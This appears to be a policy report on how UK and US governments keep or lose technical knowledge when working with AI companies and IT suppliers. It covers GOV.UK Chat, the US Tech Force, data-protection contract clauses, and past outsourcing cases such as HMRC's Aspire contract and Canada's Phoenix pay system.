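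GDS can change the models it uses. The first public version of Chat ran on an OpenAI model, and the team built the current version so that it could move to new models as they appear. The team also tested open-source models before choosing Claude for its accuracy and speed, according to Sam Dub, Chat's lead product manager. Changing the model in an agent is harder because, over a year, engineers write instructions and workarounds that suit one model's behaviour, and a rival model may respond differently to the same instructions. Anthropic's engineers know Claude's behaviour better than anyone, so their help will improve the assistant and may also tie it more closely to Claude.

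"Independently maintain" can therefore mean only that GDS looks after everything around the model. That is still a useful goal, and GDS could use a handover test to check whether its team can run, repair and replace the system after the company's staff have left. GDS could suspend the Anthropic engineers' access for two weeks and answer every alert itself. A colleague outside the team could introduce a fault, such as a change to the format of the job listings, and time the repair. The team could then connect a rival model, run the full test set, and record how far accuracy fell and how many weeks of work it took to recover.

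A handover test would delay new features for a fortnight, and GDS would have to repeat it, because a pass would soon mean little if the two engineers who found the fault resigned. The test is much more useful while the company's staff are still there to explain what went wrong. They could do so until April 2027 if DSIT used its option to extend the pilot.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that government planned to retain ownership of whatever the companies built under the tender. Ownership would let GDS change the code without permission, but GDS would still need engineers who knew how. Government has other engineers with the right background. The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) reports that government's own AI specialists agreed in November 2026 to build job-guidance tools with Liverpool City Region.

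### The US Tech Force

The British assistant has company engineers working beside an established public team. In the United States, the Trump administration closed or emptied several such teams in 2025, then recruited temporary replacements. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* reports that the General Services Administration dismantled 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, in March 2025. The Defense Digital Service closed after mass resignations, and the Internal Revenue Service had lost over 2,000 technology workers by June. Almost 20,000 left across government.

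The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the Tech Force that December. Most recruits are fellows, early-career engineers who join an agency for two years and earn $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Their managers were to come largely from technology companies. OPM named 29 partners at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large federal contracts. Partners may train fellows, lend managers, and agree to consider fellows for jobs afterwards.

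Recruitment was slow until the autumn. OPM had brought in 10 people by May 2026 and about 60 by June. On 17 November its director, Scott Kupor, put the total at "just about 500 engineers", half the target of 1,000 for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Recruiting managers from companies was even slower. Three or four were joining in May, out of a planned 100 or more. When the first was due to start at OPM, FedScoop reported that the agency had not disclosed the manager's employer.

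Most of what the fellows learn may leave with them. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the programme does not necessarily expect them to stay in government. It also reports that many will work in separate Tech Force teams, though Kupor said agencies would place some in existing units. Permanent staff will pick up little tacit knowledge from a team they rarely work with. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that the teams could become insular because they report directly to agency heads.

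The fellows should learn a good deal, as young engineers working for experienced managers usually do. In two years a fellow might understand a payments system at the Treasury better than anyone else there, and that is about when the partner companies have agreed to consider hiring her. LawAI proposes that the White House let fellows move into permanent posts without competing against the public, and that agencies send some of their own staff to the companies for a year or two. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a member of the House of Representatives proposed a quicker route to permanent jobs in November 2026.

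An older programme, the U.S. Digital Corps, suggests that the permanent route works. It began in 2022, hired early-career technologists on starting salaries of $86,000 and aimed to move them into permanent roles. The Corps's *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* reports that most of the team at FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, had some connection with the Corps. Other fellows led the first transfer of critical patient safety data from contractor-managed systems in the organ transplant network. These are the Corps's own highlights, but they show young staff strengthening the government's ability to judge suppliers and take work back from them. The Corps took on only about 70 fellows in 2024 and has not taken on a class since Trump returned to office.

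The company managers raise a different problem, loyalty. Technology companies pay senior staff much of their income in restricted stock units, shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares. Federal law generally bars government employees from taking outside pay for their government work. But Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports that the Justice Department issued an opinion in March 2026 that Tech Force members on leave from a company may keep their unvested stock.

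The opinion deals with the rule on outside pay and only touches on another law, which prohibits officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. At OPM's request, the department's lawyers assumed that managers would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". The opinion therefore leaves open the main point in dispute, which is whether managers can do that in practice.

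Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents federal employees, asked whom such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, wondered why government was replacing its existing workforce with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer.

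In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kupor said OPM would not put a former private sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision, and that the benefit of people with different experience justified "some modicum of risk". He is right that agencies are short of people who can run an engineering team, and barring those hires from procurement decisions removes the most obvious abuse.

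Engineers can determine what an agency buys long before anyone signs a contract. A manager on leave from a cloud company might design a benefits system around that company's database because he knows it best, without thinking about his shares. Eighteen months later, a procurement officer with no ties to any vendor would find that only that database fitted. Keeping the manager away from every matter that affects his employer would prevent this. But a manager from OpenAI or Microsoft whose job is to bring AI into an agency would then have to sit out most of the job, since choosing a rival's model also affects his employer. By the summer, so few company managers had started that nobody could yet point to a case of benefit or harm.

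In June 2025 the US Army tried a lighter version, commissioning four technology executives with ties to Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They advise part-time and kept their company roles, so soldiers will have little chance to learn by working beside them.

### Meta's money without Meta's engineers

The Meta-funded fellowship in Britain brings in outside experts who do not work for Meta. In *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, Dunton names five fellows: a data scientist from the Alan Turing Institute and four academics from the University of Surrey, King's College London, York and Manchester. None of them has shares in a supplier as part of the arrangement or a product to recommend.

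Under the fellows' terms, government owns the tools and the code is open, which settles in advance some questions that the GOV.UK pilot leaves until its end. CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026) adds that the fellows will build tools for defence and security teams that work offline, in places with poor connections. Tools that run on the teams' own machines will keep working whatever happens to the company that funded them.

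The fellowship still depends on the fellows, most of whom have university posts to go back to. Meta's $1 million comes to $200,000 each if they share it equally. A council that relies on their software to rank its potholes will need somebody to retrain it when the cameras change. Open code lets any competent engineer do that, including one from a small local firm, which is an advantage over a closed product. But the engineer would have to work out from the code alone what the fellow could have shown her in an afternoon.

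### Officials who leave for suppliers

People who move from government to the companies get attention mainly when they are senior. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' models for the federal government, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Matt Clifford's move in Britain caused more trouble. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, and had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, from which DSIT took the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach that the GOV.UK assistant follows.

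The science minister set out the sequence in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August, officials agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary, the top official at DSIT, which sponsors ARIA, so that Clifford could do both jobs. His appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September, and two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ministers about it (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, saying that he did not want to distract from its work, and agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. DSIT had chosen Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant six months before Clifford told officials of his plans.

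Under strict safeguards for those last two months, Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and he could not use what he had learned at ARIA to help the company. ARIA could not sign a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. The August arrangements had set similar limits on his decisions and use of information, and they lasted four days after becoming public. McDonald has since asked officials to look at strengthening the process.

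Clifford's case was unusual because he held both roles at once. Other rules apply to officials after they leave. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require senior civil servants to seek approval for outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. Approval often comes with a ban on lobbying their old colleagues. In the United States, a former official may never represent a company to the government on a specific contract or case that he worked on personally and substantially. Some officials who managed large contracts must also wait a year before taking pay from the contractor.

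These rules protect decisions and confidential information but do little to keep skills in government. A stricter rule might backfire, because good engineers would hesitate to join a department that could keep them out of the industry afterwards. Anthropic would have an obvious reason to hire a GDS developer who had spent a year working beside its engineers. She might have to promise not to lobby GDS or disclose its secrets, but she could take everything she knew about why the assistant behaves as it does, and her former colleagues would have whatever she had written down.

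## What do the companies learn from government?

An AI company can learn much of what officials know without hiring any of them. Officials enter text and documents into its products and send it feedback and error reports, and the products record how people use them. When company staff teach a class or join a project, they see how public work is organised and may hear about budgets and plans before their competitors do. Contracts cover the text and documents carefully but hardly cover what the staff see and hear.

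### Text and documents

When the UK government announced its partnership with Google, DSIT said the company would not have access to public sector data, according to Morningstar's *UK government makes deal with Google for free public services tech*. Global Government Forum's *UK government agrees deal with Google to tackle legacy tech* (2025) reports a more careful version, in which the deal did not permit Google to train AI models on government data and allowed data to be stored outside the UK only after legal and other security measures were in place.

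The first assurance fits the partnership, which transfers no data by itself, but not all of Google's work for government. Extract sends councils' planning documents to Gemini on Google's cloud, and Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* describes that work as handling sensitive government data. The second assurance is more useful because it limits what Google may do with documents it does receive. For personal data sent abroad, UK law already requires a legal measure of the kind the government mentioned: either ministers have recognised the other country's protections as adequate, or the parties have agreed approved safeguards.

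OpenAI also promises not to train on government customers' data, but it keeps some of it temporarily. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the company stores business customers' data for up to 30 days to meet legal obligations or resolve reports. The campaign group thought the same terms probably applied to ChatGPT Gov, the version for US agencies. OpenAI's published commitments for its developer service have also let authorised employees, and contractors bound to confidentiality, read customers' data to investigate suspected abuse. An automated filter can flag legitimate government work as abuse, for instance when a police analyst asks for a summary of threatening messages.

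A court can override a retention limit. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood until September. The order covered the developer service but exempted customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to store. A public body that wants a firm limit should therefore ask for no storage.

In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) decided to write its own data terms instead of relying on the vendors'. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred contractors from using government data to train or improve any model, or to inform their marketing, sales or strategy. Company employees could have read the data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the company would have had to log and justify each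 case and show the log to the government. When the contract ended, the company would have had to delete all the data, including backups, and certify in writing that it had done so. But an agency and a vendor could have agreed to change these rules for a particular order, so an agency in a hurry might have accepted weaker ones.

GSA published a revised draft in June and adopted a final clause at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Firms that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may have government data only as needed to perform the contract. The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts with a click, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, before the formal rulemaking that GSA still plans.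 It applies to older contracts only if they are amended, so it did not automatically cover the OpenAI agreement of 10 September.

British buyers of cloud services rely more on the vendor's own terms. In one of its filings for G-Cloud 15, a newer edition of the government's cloud catalogue, Google (2026) reserves the right to update the terms it posts online. Material changes normally take effect after 30 days, but changes to the data processing terms take effect immediately. A council would therefore have to keep checking the terms after signing.

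### American courts and data held in Britain

American courts can reach data stored in Britain if an American company holds it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it possesses or controls, wherever it is stored. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages and files, so the Act does not let them browse a foreign government's records. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British and American investigators send orders directly to each other's companies, but these orders may not target the other country's government. American authorities can still use their ordinary powers outside the agreement, though the company may then ask a court to cancel the order. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French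 data would never reach US authorities without French consent, though he said it had not happened. A public body can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but this does not help much with AI, because a model normally needs a prompt in plain text to answer it.

### What the privacy critics got right

The campaigners who accused ministers of handing public data to Google were wrong about the agreement. But the government had invited suspicion by announcing the partnership with little explanation, and The Stack attributed some of the outcry to the deal's lack of transparency.

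Privacy International worries that a model might take in personal data through continual fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's material, and that the data might reappear elsewhere. Both OpenAI's published terms and the UK government's assurance about Google rule out such training for the companies' general models unless the customer agrees to it. But the group also asks what happens to a person's details when Consult, the government's AI tool for sorting responses to public consultations, processes her answer. She also needs to know who can read her response and when they will delete it, which a promise not to train does not cover.

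In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 each. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that the companies might retain or repurpose the data, and that someone might subpoena it. She was right about retention and subpoenas, as the New York Times case shows. Her concern about repurposing has less force for text and documents, since both companies promise not to train on government customers' data. She also overstates the gap in the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals, when she argues that it does not hold private companies to the same standards. The Act extends to contractors that run such a system of records for an agency.

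### Usage logs

Even without the text of any prompt, a usage log may show how many people at an agency used the assistant, when they used it, which features they chose and where they gave up. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this trail "data dust" in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*. Tillipman points out that "we don't train on your data" may rule out only one use of one kind of information. A company can keep that promise and still study the logs.

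Google's terms for G-Cloud 15 treat the two kinds of information differently. Google (2026) counts a public body's prompts and documents as Customer Data, which it handles on the customer's behalf. Google is the controller of "Service Data", meaning that it decides why and how to use that data, subject to its own privacy notice. The notice covers personal information that Google generates or collects while running the service, apart from Customer Data, and lists improving Google's services as one purpose. So Google can learn from how a council uses the service without breaking a promise about the council's documents.

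The logs were the hardest part of the American clause to write. GSA's drafts protected logs but exempted technical data, such as processing times and token counts (tokens are the small chunks of text vendors use to measure usage), as long as it revealed no "government usage context". The drafts did not define that phrase. The token count for the whole federal government reveals little, but a sudden jump at one small regulator might show that it had opened a large investigation.

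Tillipman proposed three questions to settle such cases. Does the record exist because government used the system under the contract? Does it reveal how government works, and not only how the system performed? If no single record does, would the records together support a material inference about government's nonpublic activities? Her test would protect the regulator's token count. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted a definition very close to hers in September and that she was "obviously thrilled".

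The definition will be hard to enforce. The vendor sorts the records first, inside its own systems, and Tillipman noted that the June draft did not require the vendor to record how it sorted them. An official would have to suspect a mistake before asking about it.

Vendors have a reasonable case for wanting the logs. They find faults by studying use across many customers, and agencies benefit from the fixes. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, some commenters at GSA's listening session wanted metadata and logs left out of the protected data. Special restrictions may also require separate systems, and vendors will pass that cost on to agencies. Large vendors can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so strict data terms could leave agencies with fewer suppliers. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the adopted clause could keep technology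 companies out of the public sector.

### Feedback and error reports

Officials have good reason to report wrong answers, because a company cannot fix a fault it does not know about. Their reports also give the company specialist knowledge it would otherwise have to pay for. A tax officer who marks an answer as wrong and explains that Parliament abolished the relief in question does a few minutes of unpaid work on the product. A thousand such reports would show the company where its model gets tax law wrong.

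GSA's first draft would have given government ownership of all its feedback and barred the company from using feedback that contained government data to improve its system. The draft was less clear about feedback without government data, such as a complaint that the summaries are too long. Google's privacy notice treats feedback and support requests from its cloud customers as Service Data, so Google has more freedom to learn from them than from a customer's documents.

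The answers in a test set need more protection than ordinary feedback. GSA's first draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data and let agencies withhold them from the vendor but share the results. If i.AI gave Google the 413 documents on which it tested Extract, along with the correct answers, and Google trained Gemini on them, the next version might score very well on those documents but no better than before on any other council's maps. i.AI could safely send Google a few examples of each kind of mistake and keep the rest for testing.

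### How public work is organised

Much of what a vendor learns is never entered into its product. For example, a vendor might run a free two-hour workshop for a team that handles appeals against refused disability benefits. To make the exercises realistic, the trainer asks how the team processes an appeal. The team tells her that 400 arrive each week and that a caseworker spends about 40 minutes summarising the medical evidence in each. A quarter then stall because a hospital letter is missing. Staff retype everything because their case management system does not accept files from other software. The system's contract ends in two years, and the team leader mentions that her director wants a replacement plan by the summer.

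Nobody has uploaded a document or mentioned a claimant's name. A ban on training models with government data has no effect, because the vendor has received no data to train on, and it has no prompts or logs to delete. But the trainer can work out that the summaries take about 267 hours a week, the time of roughly seven full-time caseworkers, which gives her company an idea of what the department might pay for a tool that writes them. She also knows that the tool should look for the missing letter first and be offered with a new case management system. The company can start work long before its rivals read the tender.

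The trainer did nothing improper, and the team probably got a better lesson by discussing its real work. In a similar situation, when a public body consults suppliers before a tender, the UK's Procurement Act requires it to take steps to prevent those suppliers from gaining an unfair advantage. But officials may not think of a training session as a consultation, and the government describes the Google partnership as outside the Act. The department could still publish the same description of its appeals process with the tender, or the trainer could use an invented office for the exercises.

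Joint projects raise the same problem on a larger scale. Tillipman imagines an agency that pays a vendor to find out why staff abandon a task halfway through, and to fix it. The vendor is not allowed to use the agency's data in its commercial product. But its engineers may have learned a general design principle, perhaps that people give up when a form doesn't show how many steps remain. Tillipman found no rule in the June draft on whether they could apply that principle for other customers.

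She suggests that GSA borrow from the federal rules on conflicts of interest, which already cover firms that gain useful nonpublic information through one contract and then compete for another, rather than try to police what engineers remember. If the same people worked on the agency's data and on the commercial product, GSA could presume that the vendor had misused what it learned. The vendor could rebut this with dated plans or proof that separate teams did the work. This would suit a large contract but be too much for a two-hour class.

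### Budgets and plans

Google has a chance to influence plans before the government decides what to buy. Google's version of *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* notes that the arrangements "may be subject to future commercial agreements". If ministers buy the cyberattack-monitoring platform that the partnership is exploring, Google may have helped decide what the platform should do. Google is also open about wanting the next stage of work on planning applications. Its *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* describes the company as "well placed" to provide the infrastructure for extending the planning tool to more than 300 councils, if the housing ministry chooses.

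Ministers have good reasons to discuss their plans with companies, since officials who never speak to suppliers tend to write tenders for products that do not exist. At the Google summit, Kyle said he looked forward to "more hands-on support" from the company. Its engineers probably could not provide that without learning what government intends to do next.

The UK's agreements set few limits on how a company may use what it learns. The memorandum between DSIT and OpenAI covers the government's plan for AI infrastructure, but has no clause on confidentiality or on how OpenAI may use what it hears. Much of the plan is already public, but hearing which site officials prefer, or when the Treasury might release money, would be more useful to OpenAI than anything in the published version.

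American contract terms protect the same fact differently depending on how a company learns it. Tillipman writes that the June draft would prohibit a vendor from using government data about agencies' demand to shape its sales strategy. If an official pasted next year's budget into a chatbot, the figure would have some protection, but it might have none if she mentioned it to the vendor's account manager over lunch. GSA's first draft came closer to covering such a conversation, since it gave contractors no general right to use "information provided to the Contractor". But even that would bind only a company with a contract, and many free workshops do not need one.

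### What the companies tell government

Government also needs information from the companies, especially about unreleased models. In Britain most of it goes to the AI Security Institute, whose researchers need access to a model, and often details of its safeguards, to test it properly. OpenAI was already a partner of the Institute when it signed the memorandum with DSIT, and the two sides may now do joint safety research as well as share technical information.

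The memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to hand over any particular model or document. The Institute began work in 2023 without legal powers to demand them, and has relied on agreements with the companies. The companies have reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testing for free and a refusal might encourage ministers to legislate. Those reasons are weakest when the information matters most, for example when a company finds a serious fault a week before an announced launch.

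A government that pays for a model can ask for more. Under the American clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model's answers noticeably more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards. Will also reports that the government reserves the right to run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA's first draft would have gone further by requiring vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

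These rights carry a political risk because the government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant and feared officials could use it to reject vendors whose products they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left much less room for political pressure than earlier drafts. A contractor's duties under the clause also cover only the systems that agencies buy, so officials could not use them to examine a more capable model that a company was still testing in private.

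## What did past IT outsourcing do to the state's own knowledge?

Governments depended on suppliers' knowledge long before AI. From the 1990s, several governments hired large contractors to run their computer systems, and sometimes transferred the staff who ran them as well. Auditors later examined what the remaining officials could still do. Those audits are the best evidence of how a state loses technical knowledge and what it pays to recover it.

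### Why a buyer needs knowledge of its own

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that a government needs more expertise when it buys from private companies. He wrote that competition, which supporters of contracting out expected to keep suppliers honest, is often weak because government buys things that few firms sell and few other customers want, such as nuclear weapons. Government therefore has to be a "smart buyer" that knows what to buy, from whom, and whether it got what it paid for. One of his cases was Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on contractors for the clean-up and for help writing its regulations and its testimony to Congress, which left it few independent means of judging their work.

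Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1990 article *Absorptive Capacity* is about companies, but it explains why a buyer can't simply catch up later. It defines absorptive capacity as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps its scientists understand other people's. In data from 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, firms' research spending varied with how hard it was to learn in their industry, much as the theory predicted. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never recover, because it will not recognise the next important idea. They also doubted that it could quickly buy the knowledge it lacked, because the useful part often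 concerns the firm's own people and procedures.

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that people learn to run a service by running it, so a department that keeps hiring consultants denies its own staff the practice and soon needs consultants again. Lord Agnew, then a Cabinet Office minister, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by taking its most interesting problems away from its brightest people.

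Critics of the book question whether hiring consultants caused the loss of skills or followed from it. A department may hire consultants because pay limits and hiring freezes have already left it short of skills, and banning the consultants would not bring the skills back. The book also relies heavily on projects that went wrong and rarely compares them with projects that officials ran badly by themselves. It treats strategy advisers, accountants and IT contractors as one industry, although they do very different work. Some expertise is also needed so rarely that keeping it on the payroll would waste money.

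Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied 120 English NHS hospital trusts over four years and reported in a 2019 article that trusts spending more on consultants tended to be less efficient. The finding doesn't depend on a selection of famous failures, but struggling hospitals may be more likely to call in consultants, and the study did not measure what hospital staff knew.

### Government IT in seven countries

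In *Digital Era Governance* (2006), Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts, Simon Bastow and Jane Tinkler compared the IT of whole governments in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the Netherlands. They judged each government's IT by how many projects it scrapped, how its prices compared with those private customers paid, and how modern its systems were. They then assessed the IT industry's power in each country, including how far a few firms dominated government work and how much expertise officials had kept.

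Government IT tended to perform worst where suppliers had the most power. In Britain, which did badly, a handful of large firms, led by the American company EDS, held most central government IT work, and departments had kept few specialists who could challenge them. The Netherlands, where suppliers were less dominant, did much better.

The researchers had to rely partly on judgement because governments did not publish comparable figures. Seven countries are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as a badly run government both scrapping more projects and letting its suppliers become too strong. Audits of single contracts are better at showing how one led to the other.

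### The British tax authority's Aspire contract

In 1994 the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority, outsourced its computing to EDS, and many of its IT staff moved to the company. When Capgemini and Fujitsu won the work in 2004, they took over staff from EDS (The Register, 2014). By then, many of the people who knew the tax systems best had not worked for the tax authority for ten years.

The new contract, Aspire, became the government's largest technology contract after the Inland Revenue merged with Customs and Excise to form HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). According to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), HMRC had assumed a cost of £4.1 billion when it evaluated Capgemini's bid, but the auditors expected it to have spent £10.4 billion by June 2017. Of the additional £6.3 billion, £1.0 billion was for merging the Customs systems into the contract,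 £3.0 billion for more ambitious changes and a wider range of services, and £2.3 billion for a three-year extension.

Most of the increase therefore paid for more work and more time, but HMRC could not show that it had paid a fair price. Comparisons with other customers' prices indicated that it was paying above market rates. HMRC used them to negotiate savings, which it estimated at £750 million, but after 2004 it did not open any significant part of the contract to competition. The main suppliers earned profits of about 16%, which HMRC thought normal for the industry. Hodge (2014), in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*, her statement as chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, complained that HMRC had spent £5 billion without first checking whether other companies could offer a better deal.

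The Aspire contract did keep the tax system running, and it did well if judged by whether officials' computers worked. The average HMRC employee lost about 46 hours of work to unavailable computers in 2007–08, and about six and a half in 2013–14.

Outsourcing damaged HMRC's ability to manage its suppliers. The auditors concluded that HMRC was "overly dependent" on the suppliers' technical capability between 2004 and 2012. It took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems, and for how the parts worked together, only in 2012. Officials who do not know how two systems connect cannot tell whether a quote for changing one of them is reasonable. HMRC and Capgemini also changed the scope, timetable or budget of more than 80% of projects after agreeing them, which made it very hard to hold the suppliers to account.

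Between 2007 and 2009, under pressure to cut spending, HMRC gave up many of its safeguards in return for savings. These included its rights to a share of any profits above target and to put services out to competition. The auditors thought it essential that in any contract "the client retains the independent expertise to challenge the supplier".

HMRC took most of a decade to regain control of its outsourced IT. In January 2012 it agreed in principle with Capgemini to deal directly with the two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, partly to understand what they did. HMRC completed that change only in January 2015, after MPs had questioned it about the delay, according to the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016).

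HMRC then planned to bring up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff in-house by June 2017, when the contract ended. In December 2014, Capgemini accepted a full exit by that date in a non-binding agreement. Two months later, after another department announced it was extending its own IT contract, Capgemini demanded extensions too before it would release any services early. Ministers also asked HMRC for alternatives to its plan. HMRC eventually transferred far fewer people and left some services with the existing suppliers until 2020. That suited its need for stable systems, but it estimated the net benefit at £233 million to £374 million, down from £565 million under the earlier plan, mostly because it would keep paying suppliers' profits and overheads.

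The first 228 people moved to a new government-owned company in December 2015. HMRC judged that Capgemini's staff were attractive to other employers and hard to replace because of their skills in old tax systems, and the new company could offer them private-sector pay packages without setting a precedent for the civil service. Capgemini said that some of its staff had already left because of the uncertainty. HMRC was paying to recover the kind of knowledge its predecessor had outsourced two decades earlier, and in 2016 it still estimated a 25% skills gap in its IT workforce.

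### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government lost knowledge of how to pay its own employees correctly. In 2009 it began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people. It also cut about 1,200 departmental posts for pay advisers, who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that 550 posts at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, replaced them, 460 of them for advisers. Many of the experienced advisers did not move there.

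The savings depended on the new advisers working much faster. In the departments, each adviser had handled pay for an average of 184 employees. Officials expected 200 after the move and at least 400 once the new software, Phoenix, was running. In July 2015, before anyone was using Phoenix, advisers at Miramichi could manage only about 150. The auditors attributed the fall largely to a lack of training and experience. The centre already had the files of 92,000 employees but could handle only about 69,000.

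Meanwhile, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, had hired IBM to adapt a commercial payroll product. In the spring of 2012 IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives responsible for Phoenix removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, such as money owed to someone who has been filling in for a manager. Pay advisers across government knew how often such cases came up. The project team never properly sought that knowledge, and it never gave the departments in the audit a complete list of functions to check.

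The executives also cancelled a trial with one department because the software had serious defects and there was no time to reschedule. The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing. About a fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them.

Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016, and the Miramichi advisers received another 92,000 employees' files. The auditors calculated that about half of employees had an error in their pay on one payday in April 2017. Two months later, more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments was awaiting correction. A consultancy had recommended running the old and new systems in parallel and starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, but the executives did not consider its report before the launch.

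Because IBM had given a realistic price and the auditors blamed the government's management, Phoenix provides little evidence about whether suppliers exploit their customers. It provides much stronger evidence of the danger of removing experienced staff before new software has delivered the savings meant to make up for their loss.

The Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* describes a later audit that found slow progress in simplifying the government's pay rules. As a result, officials were customising Dayforce, just as they had with its predecessor, Phoenix.

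### What Britain rebuilt after 2011

British policy turned against large IT contracts while Aspire was still running. In 2011 MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee called government IT "a recipe for rip-offs". *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025) describes how the Cabinet Office discouraged IT contracts worth more than £100 million, told departments to split up the large ones as they expired, and promoted open standards. An online marketplace made it easier for small firms to sell to government, and in 2023/24 they won 44% of spending through G-Cloud.

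The government also created the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 and hired designers and developers into it. GOV.UK, which GDS launched in 2012, replaced 1,882 websites within three years, according to DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025). GDS also employs the engineers who built GOV.UK Chat and can change the model behind it. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) brought most of its IT work in-house from 2015. It trains many of its own specialists, and all its junior software engineers have come through its training programmes.

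These teams show that a government can rebuild the ability to design and run its own systems. Across the civil service, digital specialists grew from 2.8% of staff in 2018 to about 6% in 2025 (Trendall, 2025, *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*).

Government's skill at buying IT recovered less. A department that splits one large contract into twenty has to make the twenty suppliers' work fit together, which the main contractor used to do. Chad Bond, a director at the technology supplier Zaizi, told Horton that government never hired the technical and commercial staff for this, and that it had replaced its old dependence with a new one on cloud companies. Zaizi has an interest in this diagnosis because it benefited from the reforms and sells services to government, but public sector leaders largely agree with it. In the survey for DSIT's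 review, only 28% thought their organisation had enough in-house capability to monitor suppliers and improve their performance. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* quotes the Public Accounts Committee's conclusion that government "has struggled to act as an 'intelligent customer'", a British term similar in meaning to "smart buyer".

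Contractors still do a good deal of the government's digital work. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) concluded that the public sector needed more of the right people to modernise its services. Beyond the Vote's summary of that report, also titled *Rewiring the state* (2026), says contractors account for 40% of the cost of digital staff. DSIT's figures for 2023 are similar. Contractors made up 18% of permanent and contract staff but 39% of the cost, because each cost an average of £182,000 a year, against £61,000 for a permanent employee. The summary says contractors earn three times a civil servant's salary, but DSIT measured what they cost the employer, and contractors may not receive all of that.

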